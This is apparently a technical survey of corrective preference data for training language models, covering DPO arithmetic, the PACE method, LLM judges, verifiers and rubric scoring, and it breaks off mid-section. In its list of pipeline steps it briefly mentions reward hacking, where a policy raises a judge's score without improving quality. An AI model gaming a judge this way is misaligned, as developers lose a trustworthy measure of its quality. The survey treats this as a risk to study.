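# Corrective preference data for open-ended generation: AI feedback and LLM judges as labellers

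## Preference pairs, corrections and AI judges

Corrective preference data is training data for language models in which each item contains a prompt, a faulty response the model itself wrote, and a corrected version. Training on this data should shift the model towards the corrected versions and away from its own mistakes. In mathematics, a known answer shows which responses failed and whether a correction succeeded. An essay, a piece of advice or a summary has no such answer, so another AI model has to find the fault, write the correction and judge the result. That model's judgement therefore limits the quality of the training data.

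Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate good example responses. They then train it on preferences, in the form of comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this last stage is practical because it is often easier to collect judgements about which of two responses is better than to have experts write good ones. When people supply the comparisons, the approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the approach's origins to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning.

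### Learning from preference pairs

The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Suppose a user wants a short email telling colleagues that the budget meeting has moved to Tuesday 14 April at 10, in the same room, with figures due by Friday. The policy writes: "Hi all, the budget meeting is now on Tuesday 15 April at 10, same room. Please send me your figures by Friday." Changing 15 to 14 corrects the email, and the two versions form a preference pair, with the corrected email as the chosen response and the original draft as the rejected one.

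Learning from such labels requires an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. It gives each response a hidden reward, r, a number standing for its quality. The chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

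where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Rewards of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of 102 and 101.

A preference pair doesn't show whether the chosen response was good. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical model whose responses usually merit 9 out of 10. It is trained on pairs in which the chosen response merits 8 and the rejected one 6. This training could make the model worse even though every label is correct.

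The older way of using the Bradley-Terry model has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. The best possible policy under that objective has a known form: take the starting policy's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

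r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt and y a response. π(y | x) is the policy's probability of producing y in answer to x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, log is the natural logarithm, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that subtraction. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a single pair is

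loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ).

Training adjusts the policy to lower the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss is small when the policy, compared with its starting point, has raised the probability of the chosen response by a much larger factor than that of the rejected one.

The email shows the arithmetic. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the policy at first gives the draft a log-probability of −40 and the corrected version −42, so that it is about seven times as likely to write the wrong date as the right one. (The figures are invented, but their proportions are reasonable.)

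| | Log-probability of corrected email | Log-probability of draft | β × difference in changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, outcome A | −40 | −45 | 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 | 0.40 |
| After training, outcome B | −45 | −50 | 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 | 0.40 |

Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, for every pair. In outcome A, the corrected email has become more likely and the draft less likely, as intended. In outcome B, both have become less likely, the draft more so, but the loss is the same as in outcome A. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out, DPO constrains only the gap between the two responses, and the probability they lose in outcome B goes to responses that nobody has labelled.

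Each pair also has less effect on the policy as the policy learns it. In the update formula that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 by the time the gap in the table reaches 0.7, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly count for more.

### Verifiers, open-ended tasks and LLM judges

This arithmetic is the same no matter who or what decided that the corrected email was better. In mathematics, that decision usually comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a response is correct, normally by comparing it with a known answer.

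An open-ended task has many acceptable responses and no single answer to check against. MT-bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, includes both open-ended tasks and tasks with one correct answer. One question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0, and a few lines of code can check for that answer. Another asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Thousands of different posts would be acceptable, and a good one might share almost no phrases with any reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found it extremely hard to write rules for grading such responses, and they considered the standard measures of word overlap ineffective.

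The email is open-ended too, but it contains one detail that anyone can check. The prompt gives the correct date, so a wrong date is about the easiest fault for a labeller to find. A weak argument or a condescending tone is harder to identify because the prompt contains no correct version to compare it with.

AI feedback means scores, preferences, critiques or rewrites that an AI model produces instead of a person. Its main appeal is that it costs less than human feedback. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, distinguish the probability that a human prefers one response to another from the probability that an AI labeller does. A policy trained on AI labels learns the AI labeller's probability. If the two probabilities differ systematically, collecting more AI labels does not close the gap, because the policy only fits the AI labeller's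 preferences more closely.

The AI labeller is most often an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to assess responses. Zheng and colleagues describe three ways of using one. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two responses, then picks the better response or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one response. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics, but open-ended tasks mostly lack such a solution. Comparing many candidates takes a lot of computation because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring takes less, but scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparison is central to collecting preferences, while scoring matters most where an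 application needs an absolute grade, as in feedback on students' work.

The weakness of scores could be a serious problem for corrections. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two LLM judges assessed written descriptions of a simulated landing craft, either by scoring each description or by comparing them. Both judges were more accurate when comparing. The stronger judge gained more from comparison because its scores bunched at the extremes. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of the pairs formed from its scores were ties. When the same judge ranked the descriptions, under 3% of pairs tied. The difficulty probably carries over to prose, although the landing-craft task is very different. An email and its corrected version might both get 8 out of 10, in which case the scores would not yield a preference pair.

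### Selected pairs and corrective pairs

Preference data usually consists of selected pairs. A judge or verifier picks a better and a worse response from several sampled for the same prompt, and neither is rewritten. A corrective pair starts from the policy's own draft. A reviser, a model that rewrites drafts, produces the chosen response from that draft, and the draft becomes the rejected response.

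Suppose the policy answers the email request a second time: "Dear colleagues, Please note that the budget meeting will now take place on Tuesday 14 April at 10, in the usual room. I would be grateful for your figures by Friday. Kind regards, Sam." The date is right, and a judge would reasonably prefer this email to the first draft. But the two differ in greeting, length, politeness and sign-off as well. The label applies to the whole email, so training on this pair makes formal emails more likely along with correct dates. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, because the pair does not show which difference led to the preference. They propose using minimal contrasts, which are pairs whose responses differ as little as possible except in what matters.

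The DPO loss shows why that could work. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The two emails in the corrective pair are identical up to the date, so the tokens before it contribute the same amount to both sides of the subtraction and cancel exactly. The words after the date cancel only approximately, since they follow different dates, but almost all of the remaining difference comes from the choice between 14 and 15. Outcome A in the table is roughly the result of raising the policy's chance of writing 14 at that point from 12% to 99% and changing nothing else about the email. The emails in the selected pair differ from the first word, so they have no identical opening to cancel.

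In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for mathematics. They argue that a lucky success and an unrelated failure may have little in common, and that training on such pairs gives erratic updates, whereas a corrected solution can share its opening steps with the faulty one and diverge at the error.

Over a large dataset, the irrelevant differences in selected pairs may average out, with formal emails losing about as often as they win. But this only happens if the judge has no consistent bias towards formality or length, and LLM judges do have such biases. Corrective pairs can be biased too, because a reviser can introduce its usual style while fixing the date. A close contrast also concentrates the training signal whether or not the correction is right, so if the reviser had changed a correct 14 to 15, the policy would learn the wrong date just as precisely.

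Real corrections are not as tidy as the one in the email. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo revise responses by a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for clarity, correctness and engagement, then measured how similar the two responses in each pair were. The revised pairs shared 43% of their tokens on average, against 39% for pairs that a judge had selected from the smaller model's own samples. Turning one response into the other took about 1,100 single-character edits for the revised pairs and about 1,260 for the selected pairs. The researchers describe their pairs as the most closely matched by a wide margin, but the margin over the selected pairs looks rather narrow, and a revision of 1,100 characters does much more than correct a date.

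### The proposal and its steps

In February 2026, Rao and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology, Huawei and Tsinghua University presented PACE, a method that uses known answers to turn a policy's failed attempts at mathematics problems into corrective pairs. They propose, as one future direction, extending PACE to open-ended generation with AI feedback such as an LLM judge, but they do not test this. They train only on mathematics problems and list code and general domains as unexplored.

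Parts of the idea are older. The revisions that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues collected in 2024 already covered a broad range of prompts and needed no known answer. But their recipe takes the reviser's output as the chosen response without a separate check that it improves on the draft. PACE does check its corrections, and it relies on the known answer to do so. An open-ended version would have to put a judge's opinion in that place. Its steps, in order, would be these:

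1. Find a fault. The policy responds to a prompt, and a model reads the draft and identifies what, if anything, needs correcting.
2. Correct it. A reviser rewrites the draft. The reviser may be the policy itself or a stronger model.
3. Judge the result. An LLM judge compares the correction with the draft, or scores both.
4. Filter. The pipeline discards corrections that the judge does not prefer. Some that are no improvement will get through, and these are false positives.
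5. Train. The remaining corrective pairs go into DPO or a similar method.
6. Repeat. The updated policy writes new drafts, and the cycle starts again. Each round against the same judge gives the policy another opportunity for reward hacking, which means raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the score should measure.
7. Evaluate. A reference judge, meaning a stronger judge or a panel of judges that played no part in training, compares the final policy's responses with those of the original model.

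## Corrective pairs when the answer is known

PACE needs no stronger model, because the policy acts as its own reviser and sees the known answer while it writes the correction.

### How PACE builds a pair

For each problem, PACE samples two solutions from the policy, with enough randomness that they usually differ, and a verifier compares their final answers with the known answer. If both are right, PACE drops the problem. If only one is right, the two form an ordinary selected pair. PACE uses correction only when both are wrong. It then gives the policy the problem, one of the failed solutions and the known answer, and instructs it to write a correct step-by-step solution that ends with that answer.

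In one problem that Rao and colleagues print, z is purely imaginary and (2 + i)z = 1 + ai³. The task is to find |a + z|, which is √5. Writing z as bi turns the equation into 2bi − b = 1 − ai. The policy's failed solution reaches this equation, then adds a stray bi to the left-hand side and goes wrong from there. The correction opens with much the same steps but leaves out the stray term and arrives at √5.

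The policy had the answer when it wrote the correction, so a correct last line is weak evidence that the reasoning supports it. PACE therefore removes the final answer from the correction and has the policy continue from the reasoning alone, always taking the most probable next token. PACE adds the correction to the training set only if this continuation produces the known answer.

The filter doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In the √5 example, the correction states that 2b = a, but the equation gives 2b = −a. With b = −1, the incorrect equation would make a equal to −2, but the next step gives the correct value of 2, which doesn't follow. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections still contain minor logical errors. The reasoning steps in this example also end by stating √5, so if the filter removes only the closing answer line, the policy can copy the result from the line above.

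PACE then pairs the correction with whichever failed solution has the higher probability under the policy. Because the published algorithm always shows the reviser the first failed solution, by symmetry roughly half of these pairs should contain a failed solution that the correction was not based on. The two responses in a pair are still similar. Their average similarity was about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, as measured with a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors for comparison.

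The policy is then trained with DPO. In the next round, the updated policy generates the solutions and serves as the reference policy. The experiments used four rounds of 40,000 problems each.

No step in this procedure produces a description of the error. The paper describes the reviser as finding where the reasoning diverged, but the printed prompt includes an instruction not to explain why the earlier attempt was wrong. Because the policy is given the correct answer, it can sometimes write a good solution without working out what was wrong with the bad one.

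### Why more samples admit more lucky guesses

The usual alternative to correction is to build selected pairs from more samples, such as 16 per problem. Rao and colleagues argue that this fills the training set with solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

Let a be the probability that the policy solves a problem properly, and e the probability that the verifier accepts a solution that is not correct. Suppose that the verifier accepts every correct solution. It then accepts a share a of all solutions because they are right and a further share (1 − a)e by mistake. Among accepted solutions, the share of false positives is

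(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 solutions and accepts every correct one, along with 5% of the incorrect ones (e = 0.05). If 10% of the solutions are correct (a = 0.1), it accepts 100 correct solutions and 45 incorrect ones, so 31% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 1% are correct (a = 0.01), it accepts 10 correct solutions and about 50 incorrect ones, so 83% is wrong. The verifier is equally strict in both cases, but the harder problem has fewer correct solutions to accept.

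A solution with a correct final answer can still be very bad. One problem is to find the integer part of √2 and the reciprocal of its decimal part, which is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. In one of 16 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B calculated 2.42, produced strings of unrelated words, and then gave 2.414 as its final answer. A verifier that compares only final answers accepts this solution.

The number of samples, N, affects which problems enter the training set, even though it does not appear in the formula. When e is 0.05, a problem that the policy solves properly 1% of the time has a 12% chance of producing at least one accepted solution in two attempts, and about a 63% chance in 16. Heavy sampling therefore adds more hard problems, for which most accepted solutions are wrong.

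Rao and colleagues prove a version of this for problems whose first accepted solution arrives on the Nth attempt. They treat every value of a as equally likely, then update on seeing one acceptance in N tries. A later first acceptance makes low values of a more plausible, and lower values of a mean more false positives, so the expected share rises strictly with N. Under these assumptions, the expected share is eN / (1 + eN). They also give a cruder estimate that assumes the problem's true acceptance rate is exactly 1/N.

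| First accepted solution arrives on attempt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of false positives, e = 0.05 | 9% | 17% | 29% | 44% |
| Cruder estimate, e = 0.05 | 5% | 16% | 37% | 79% |

The two rows differ considerably in how severe the problem becomes, and both assume that e is the same for every problem, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. But the direction seems right. When mathematicians re-marked accepted solutions by Qwen3-8B, they rejected 28% of those that had taken the policy two attempts and 49% of those that had taken five to eight.

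That argument covers independent attempts, though, and a correction is not independent. In PACE, the policy writes a correction after failing a problem twice and being shown the answer, so reaching that answer is much weaker evidence of good reasoning than it would be for an ordinary sample. Two-sample exploration keeps many hard problems out of the selected pairs, but the correction step brings some of them back, and only the filter can catch invented reasoning.

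### The cost of learning rare solutions

Heavy sampling has a second cost, which remains even with a perfect verifier. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability a, and training is supposed to raise this to η. The new policy must then differ from the old one by at least

KL(new ‖ old) ≥ η log(η/a) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − a)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The right-hand side is the divergence between the policies after sorting all responses into two groups, correct and incorrect. Sorting can only hide differences between the policies, so the full divergence is at least this large.

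If a correct solution turns up once in N samples, a is roughly 1/N, and for large N the bound is approximately η log N − H(η), where H(η) depends only on the target. The required divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of N. Raising the success rate to 90% takes a divergence of at least 0.37 for a problem the policy solves half the time, and at least 2.18 for one it solves once in 16 attempts.

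Rao and colleagues also measured the drift of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of test problems. It was 0.0071 after training on pairs selected from 16 samples, 0.0031 with two samples and 0.0029 with PACE. These figures are not comparable with the bound, which concerns a single problem the policy has learned to solve. Nearly all of PACE's advantage here seems to come from drawing only two samples, since the model drifts almost as little with plain selection from two samples.

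The bound also applies regardless of where the correct solution came from. Going from one success in 16 to nine in ten requires the same minimum shift whether the policy learns from a lucky sample or from a correction. The bound is therefore a reason to leave very hard problems out of training, but not much of a reason to prefer corrections.

### How much the correction adds

The main experiments trained three models and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with three random seeds for each method. The comparison method, DPO-R1, selects its pairs from N samples without correction.

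| Model | Before training | Selection, 2 samples | Selection, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE outperforms 16-sample selection on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and roughly matches it on Qwen3-4B. It generates at most three solutions per problem, and its measured processing time was about a fifth of the 16-sample method's on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and about a quarter on Qwen3-8B.

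Two-sample selection is the better baseline for measuring the effect of correction, because PACE begins the same way and differs only when both solutions fail. The correction step adds only small gains of 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, both methods' scores varied by about 0.5 points between seeds, and 3.8 of the 4.3 points that PACE gained over the untrained model came without correction.

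Llama-3.1-8B's result may be partly due to how few of its corrections were kept. With this model, PACE produced 6,197 training pairs and two-sample selection produced 5,246, so corrections made up only about 15% of PACE's pairs. On Qwen3-4B they made up roughly two thirds (10,717 pairs against 3,479), but the gain was still under a point.

A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave every method exactly 5,000 pairs. Selection scored 21.3 or 21.4 whether it drew two, four, eight or 16 samples, and PACE scored 21.9. PACE's small lead slightly favours correction. The nearly constant selection scores count more strongly against the theory about lucky guesses, because if false positives did much damage, training on pairs from 16 samples should have produced a lower score than training on pairs from two.

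The wider evidence on heavy sampling is mixed. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell as the number of samples rose. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) also found in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* that more attempts per problem eventually lowered accuracy, although they suspect the cause was problems that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. But both larger Qwen3 models did at least slightly better with 16 samples than with two. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, answering without extended reasoning, selection improved steadily from 33.7 with two samples to 36.3 with 16, while PACE reached only 34.1.

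Rao and colleagues then removed or changed parts of PACE one at a time, again on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Variant | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACE | 22.2 | |
| No correction step | 21.7 | −0.5 |
| No filter | 21.0 | −1.2 |
| Random failures as rejected responses | 19.8 | −2.4 |
| Reviser sees the true answer but not the failed solution | 18.0 | −4.2 |
| Supervised training on the corrections, with no rejected responses | 11.0 | −11.2 |

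Every altered version that still uses corrections does worse than having no correction step. Skipping the filter turns a gain of half a point into a loss of 0.7. Hiding the failed solution from the reviser lowers the score far more, which the researchers attribute to the reviser merely rationalizing the answer it was given. Supervised training to imitate the corrections, with no contrasting examples, leaves the model well below the 17.9 it scored before any training. Corrections seem to help only when they are based on the actual draft, pass a check and are paired with a relevant failure, and even then they help only a little.

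Another method that corrects after two failures gave similar results. *Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi, 2025) used a search over reasoning steps to find a strong and a weak solution to each problem. When both were wrong, the model reflected on its errors and tried again. When both were right, which happened in 68% of cases, a smaller model supplied the mistakes. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the self-correction data to training raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 62.2% to 63.2%, but lowered it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 88.7% to 88.3%. Accuracy on AMC competition problems rose much more, from 26.5% to 34.9%, but for a version of the model already tuned for mathematics it fell from 47.0% to 44.1%.

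### Training with corrupted answers

To test how bad labels affect PACE, Rao and colleagues replaced the known answer with 0 for 20% of the problems. With 16-sample selection, a solution matched the false 0 in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.9% for PACE and 4.3% for two-sample selection. After four rounds, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.4 with PACE, 19.1 with 16-sample selection and 12.7 with two-sample selection.

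PACE finished first, but calling it "robust" may be too strong. It scored 1.8 points lower than with clean answers, while 16-sample selection, which led for the first three rounds, lost 1.6. Two-sample selection matched the fewest false answers but lost 9 points, so the rate at which a method matches corrupted labels is a poor predictor of how much they hurt it. The researchers attribute this collapse to a shortage of training pairs, but corruption reduced the supply by only 12%, which seems too little to explain it.

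The corruption was also easy to filter out. Sensible reasoning rarely leads to 0 when the true answer is something else, so a filter that regenerates the answer from the reasoning will reject most of these cases. An LLM judge that favours a certain style makes different errors, and this test doesn't show how PACE would handle them.

### Other ways to build the pairs

The idea of learning from a draft and a better version of it predates PACE by several years. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, left the original model unchanged and trained a second model, the corrector, to improve its output. They collected many responses to each prompt, scored them and paired lower-scoring responses with higher-scoring ones. Training favoured pairs in which the better response scored much higher but still resembled the worse one, so the corrector learned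 to make useful changes without starting afresh. On GSM8K problems recast as short programs, the corrector raised accuracy from 8.6% to 21.3%. Accuracy reached 24.2% when the corrector worked only on drafts known to be wrong, which implies that it otherwise made some correct drafts wrong.

That corrector has to run every time the model answers a question. Corrective pairs instead train the improvement into the policy, but they require good corrections beforehand. Xu and colleagues' method, RISE, avoids writing corrections by working backwards. It takes a correct solution and has the model introduce an error by replacing, swapping or deleting around ten tokens in a step. The original step becomes the chosen response and the altered one the rejected response. Nearly any change to a number or symbol makes a calculation wrong, so breaking one is much easier than repairing it, and even a small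 model can produce reliable pairs.

The drawback is that the policy was told to make the error in the rejected step and may not make that error unprompted. Xu and colleagues partly address this by choosing error types found in the models' own solutions, such as miscalculations and dropped terms. They also add a loss term that stops the correct step from becoming less probable, a known risk when DPO trains on near-identical responses. Adding pairs with injected errors to ordinary selected pairs improved accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by a little under two points for Qwen2-7B and about one for Llama-3.1-8B.

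A stronger reviser can offer solutions that the policy would not find. In *SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a large teacher model reviews a smaller student's failed solution, locates the first wrong step, explains the cause and rewrites the step. The teacher's correction is the preferred response, and the student's attempt to correct its own solution is the rejected one. In one example, the task is to find the largest x outside the domain of f(f(x)), where f(x) = 1/(2x − 5). The student had wrongly expanded 1 − 5(x − 2.5) as 1 − 5x. When it reviewed its work, it marked this step as correct and changed the last step instead. The teacher found the faulty expansion and reached the right answer, 27/10.

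The teacher can see the reference solution when it does this, but the student cannot. Another model, the inspector, compares each correction with the same solution and returns faulty ones for revision, up to three times. This training raised a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from 62.4% to 70.2% on MATH. The gain is far larger than PACE's, but Yang and colleagues did not compare it with DPO on ordinary selected pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the corrections. A more recent method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also trains small models to find and repair individual faulty steps, and one variant adds a teacher's explanations of the errors.

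Corrections can also teach a model when to revise. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to end each solution with a special token that means either "stop" or "refine". After a wrong solution, the chosen continuation is "refine" followed by the dataset's reference solution, and the rejected continuation is "stop". The faulty draft is part of the prompt, so the training doesn't directly push the model away from it. Llama-3.2-1B reached 28.1% accuracy on GSM8K with this method, compared with 26.2% for supervised training that included the model's own correct solutions. Removing the preference loss and keeping only imitation lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, which is consistent with PACE's poor result with supervised training alone.

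These methods all concern tasks in which a reference answer or solution can settle whether a correction is right. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) relies less on the known answer. It trains search agents, which are language models that answer a question by repeatedly searching and reading. Such an agent can drift from the original question. In one case, an agent had to identify a video game released between 2001 and 2007, lost the dates while rewording its query, and answered with *It Takes Two*, which was not released in that period. The known answer shows that the search failed, but not which query was at fault.

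BOUND uses a teacher model to judge each step of a student model's search. Before judging a step, the teacher writes a short brief covering the original target of the search, its key constraints, the evidence so far, what is missing and whether the search has drifted. It then judges the student's next step without seeing the result. If the search ended in a wrong answer and the teacher finds a specific error that it can correct, the corrected step and the student's step form a pair, both continuing from the same point in the search. Successful searches also provide pairs, in which answering once there is enough evidence is preferred to making another needless query.

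Niu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 2,424 pairs and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions over a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy rose from 14.9% to 29.6%, compared with 24.8% for supervised imitation of the teacher's complete searches. When the teacher wrote its corrections without seeing the student's step or the error in it, accuracy was only 24.6%. PACE also did worse when its reviser could not see the failed solution. Accuracy was 21.7% when the student wrote the alternatives instead of the teacher, and 21.2% when the teacher worked without the brief.

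So a teacher's opinion about individual steps can produce useful corrective pairs, at least when a known answer has already separated the failed searches from the successful ones. BOUND checks a finished pair's format, whether the two steps really differ, and whether information meant only for the teacher has leaked into the text. It doesn't check whether the corrected step would have led to the right answer.

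## What a known answer does, and what can replace it on open-ended tasks

PACE uses the known answer in four ways, and an open-ended version would need a substitute for each:

1. It shows which drafts failed.
2. It guides the reviser.
3. It tests the correction, because the policy must reach the answer again from the reasoning alone.
4. It fixes which response is chosen.

An invented example shows what an open-ended task lacks. A patient pastes part of an antibiotic's leaflet into a chatbot: "Take one capsule every eight hours. If you forget one, take it when you remember, but skip it if the next is due within two hours. Finish the course even if you feel better." The patient forgot the 2 pm capsule, it is now 9 pm, and the next one is due at 10 pm. The policy replies: "Don't worry, this happens to lots of people. Take the missed capsule now and your next one at 10 as normal. If you feel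 unwell, call your pharmacist."

The reply contains a serious error, since the patient should skip the missed capsule, but it is also kind, short and right about the 10 pm dose. Quality comes in degrees, so no natural line separates failed drafts from the rest, and almost any draft could be a little better. The reviser has no answer to work towards, and the qualities of a good reply can conflict. Explaining why to skip the capsule makes the reply more useful but also longer. PACE's test doesn't work here either, because the policy could finish the advice in many acceptable ways. Once a reply is safe, two competent pharmacists could disagree about whether the opening reassurance improves it, and neither ranking would be a mistake.

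### Reference responses and partial checks

The closest thing to a known answer is a reference response, a good reply to the same prompt by an expert or a stronger model. It adds facts and judgement that the policy may lack. A reviser can use it much as PACE's reviser uses the known answer, but a draft that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse.

Counting the words a response shares with a reference is a poor way to score open-ended writing. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist*. One response ran to 688 words, dismissed the request as a misinterpretation, and received a human rating of 1 out of 5. A 58-word appeal received a 4. Their scores on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, were 0.06 and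 0.08. The researchers also trained a small model on existing human ratings to compare responses with references, and it scored the two responses 0.45 and 0.82. When they used ROUGE-L as the training reward instead, the policy's responses became worse than before training.

Another approach, which needs no judge during training, is to extract from the reference only what a program can check. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the reference's key points and pick a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in total. For each key point, the reward is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference (gaps allowed), divided by the length of the longer keyword list. The model also wrote short programs to check properties such as length and formatting.

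They used these rewards in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average across five open-ended benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 46.4. A conventional reward model raised it to 44.5, and DPO on selected pairs raised it to 44.0. The comparison with DPO is a little uneven because the keyword rewards used references written by GPT-4o-mini, whereas the DPO pairs contained only the policy's own responses.

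A keyword check would probably miss the error in the capsule reply. The draft mentions the missed capsule, the 10 pm dose and the pharmacist, just as a good reply would, but it has "take" where it should have "skip". Adding "skip" to the keywords would catch this draft but also give credit for "don't skip it".

Programs are much better suited than LLM judges to checking exact properties, such as a word limit or a required phrase, which judges often get wrong. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses both. A model writes a checking program only when it is highly confident that code can determine whether a response meets a requirement, and the method averages the program's result with a judge's score.

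### Rebuilding part of the prompt, and test cases

Sometimes the prompt can supply the missing answer. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first released in August 2025, that hides part of the prompt and tests whether a model can rebuild it from the response. Suppose a prompt says that a box contains 3 red and 5 blue balls and asks for the total. With the 5 hidden, a model can subtract the 3 red balls from a response of 8 to recover the 5, but a response of 9 would give 6, which doesn't match the prompt.

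In general, DuPO splits the prompt x into a part that stays visible, x_k, and a hidden part, x_u. A model uses the response y and x_k to produce a reconstruction, x̂_u, and the reward is

r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ · d(x_u, x̂_u)),

where d measures the difference between the hidden part and its reconstruction, and λ sets how sharply the reward falls as that difference grows. In mathematics, d records whether two numbers match. In translation, the model translates the response back into the original language, and d compares the result with the original text.

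DuPO samples several answers to each problem and keeps a hidden number only if exactly one of those answers can be used to recover it. Without this filter, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B. Training with the filter raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 67.9% to 74.4%, and in a separate run DuPO performed about as well as training on the true answers. It also improved a 7-billion-parameter translation model on all three automatic quality measures across 756 language pairs.

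These are strong results without labelled answers, but both tasks require the response to preserve information from the prompt, which advice doesn't have to do in the same way. If DuPO hid the time of the next dose, a model could recover "10" from the flawed reply as easily as from a correct one. She and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended tasks remain a challenge and suggest hiding a story's theme, style or tone, but a dull story that repeatedly states its theme would presumably do very well on such a test.

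Test cases, which pair a program's input with the output it should produce, are another source of answers, and a model can write both parts. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used such cases to label preference pairs, taking the expected outputs either from frontier models or from agreement among many sampled solutions. Accuracy on MATH rose from 58.3% to 68.6% for one model, and another's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 21.1 to 24.3. Unlike a frontier model, agreement among the policy's own samples adds no outside knowledge, so an error that most of them share will pass.

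Advice can't be run on new inputs as code can, so the nearest equivalent to a test case is a specific question about the text, such as whether it tells the patient to skip a missed capsule.

### Scoring a response with a rubric

A rubric collects such questions into a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula:

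score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

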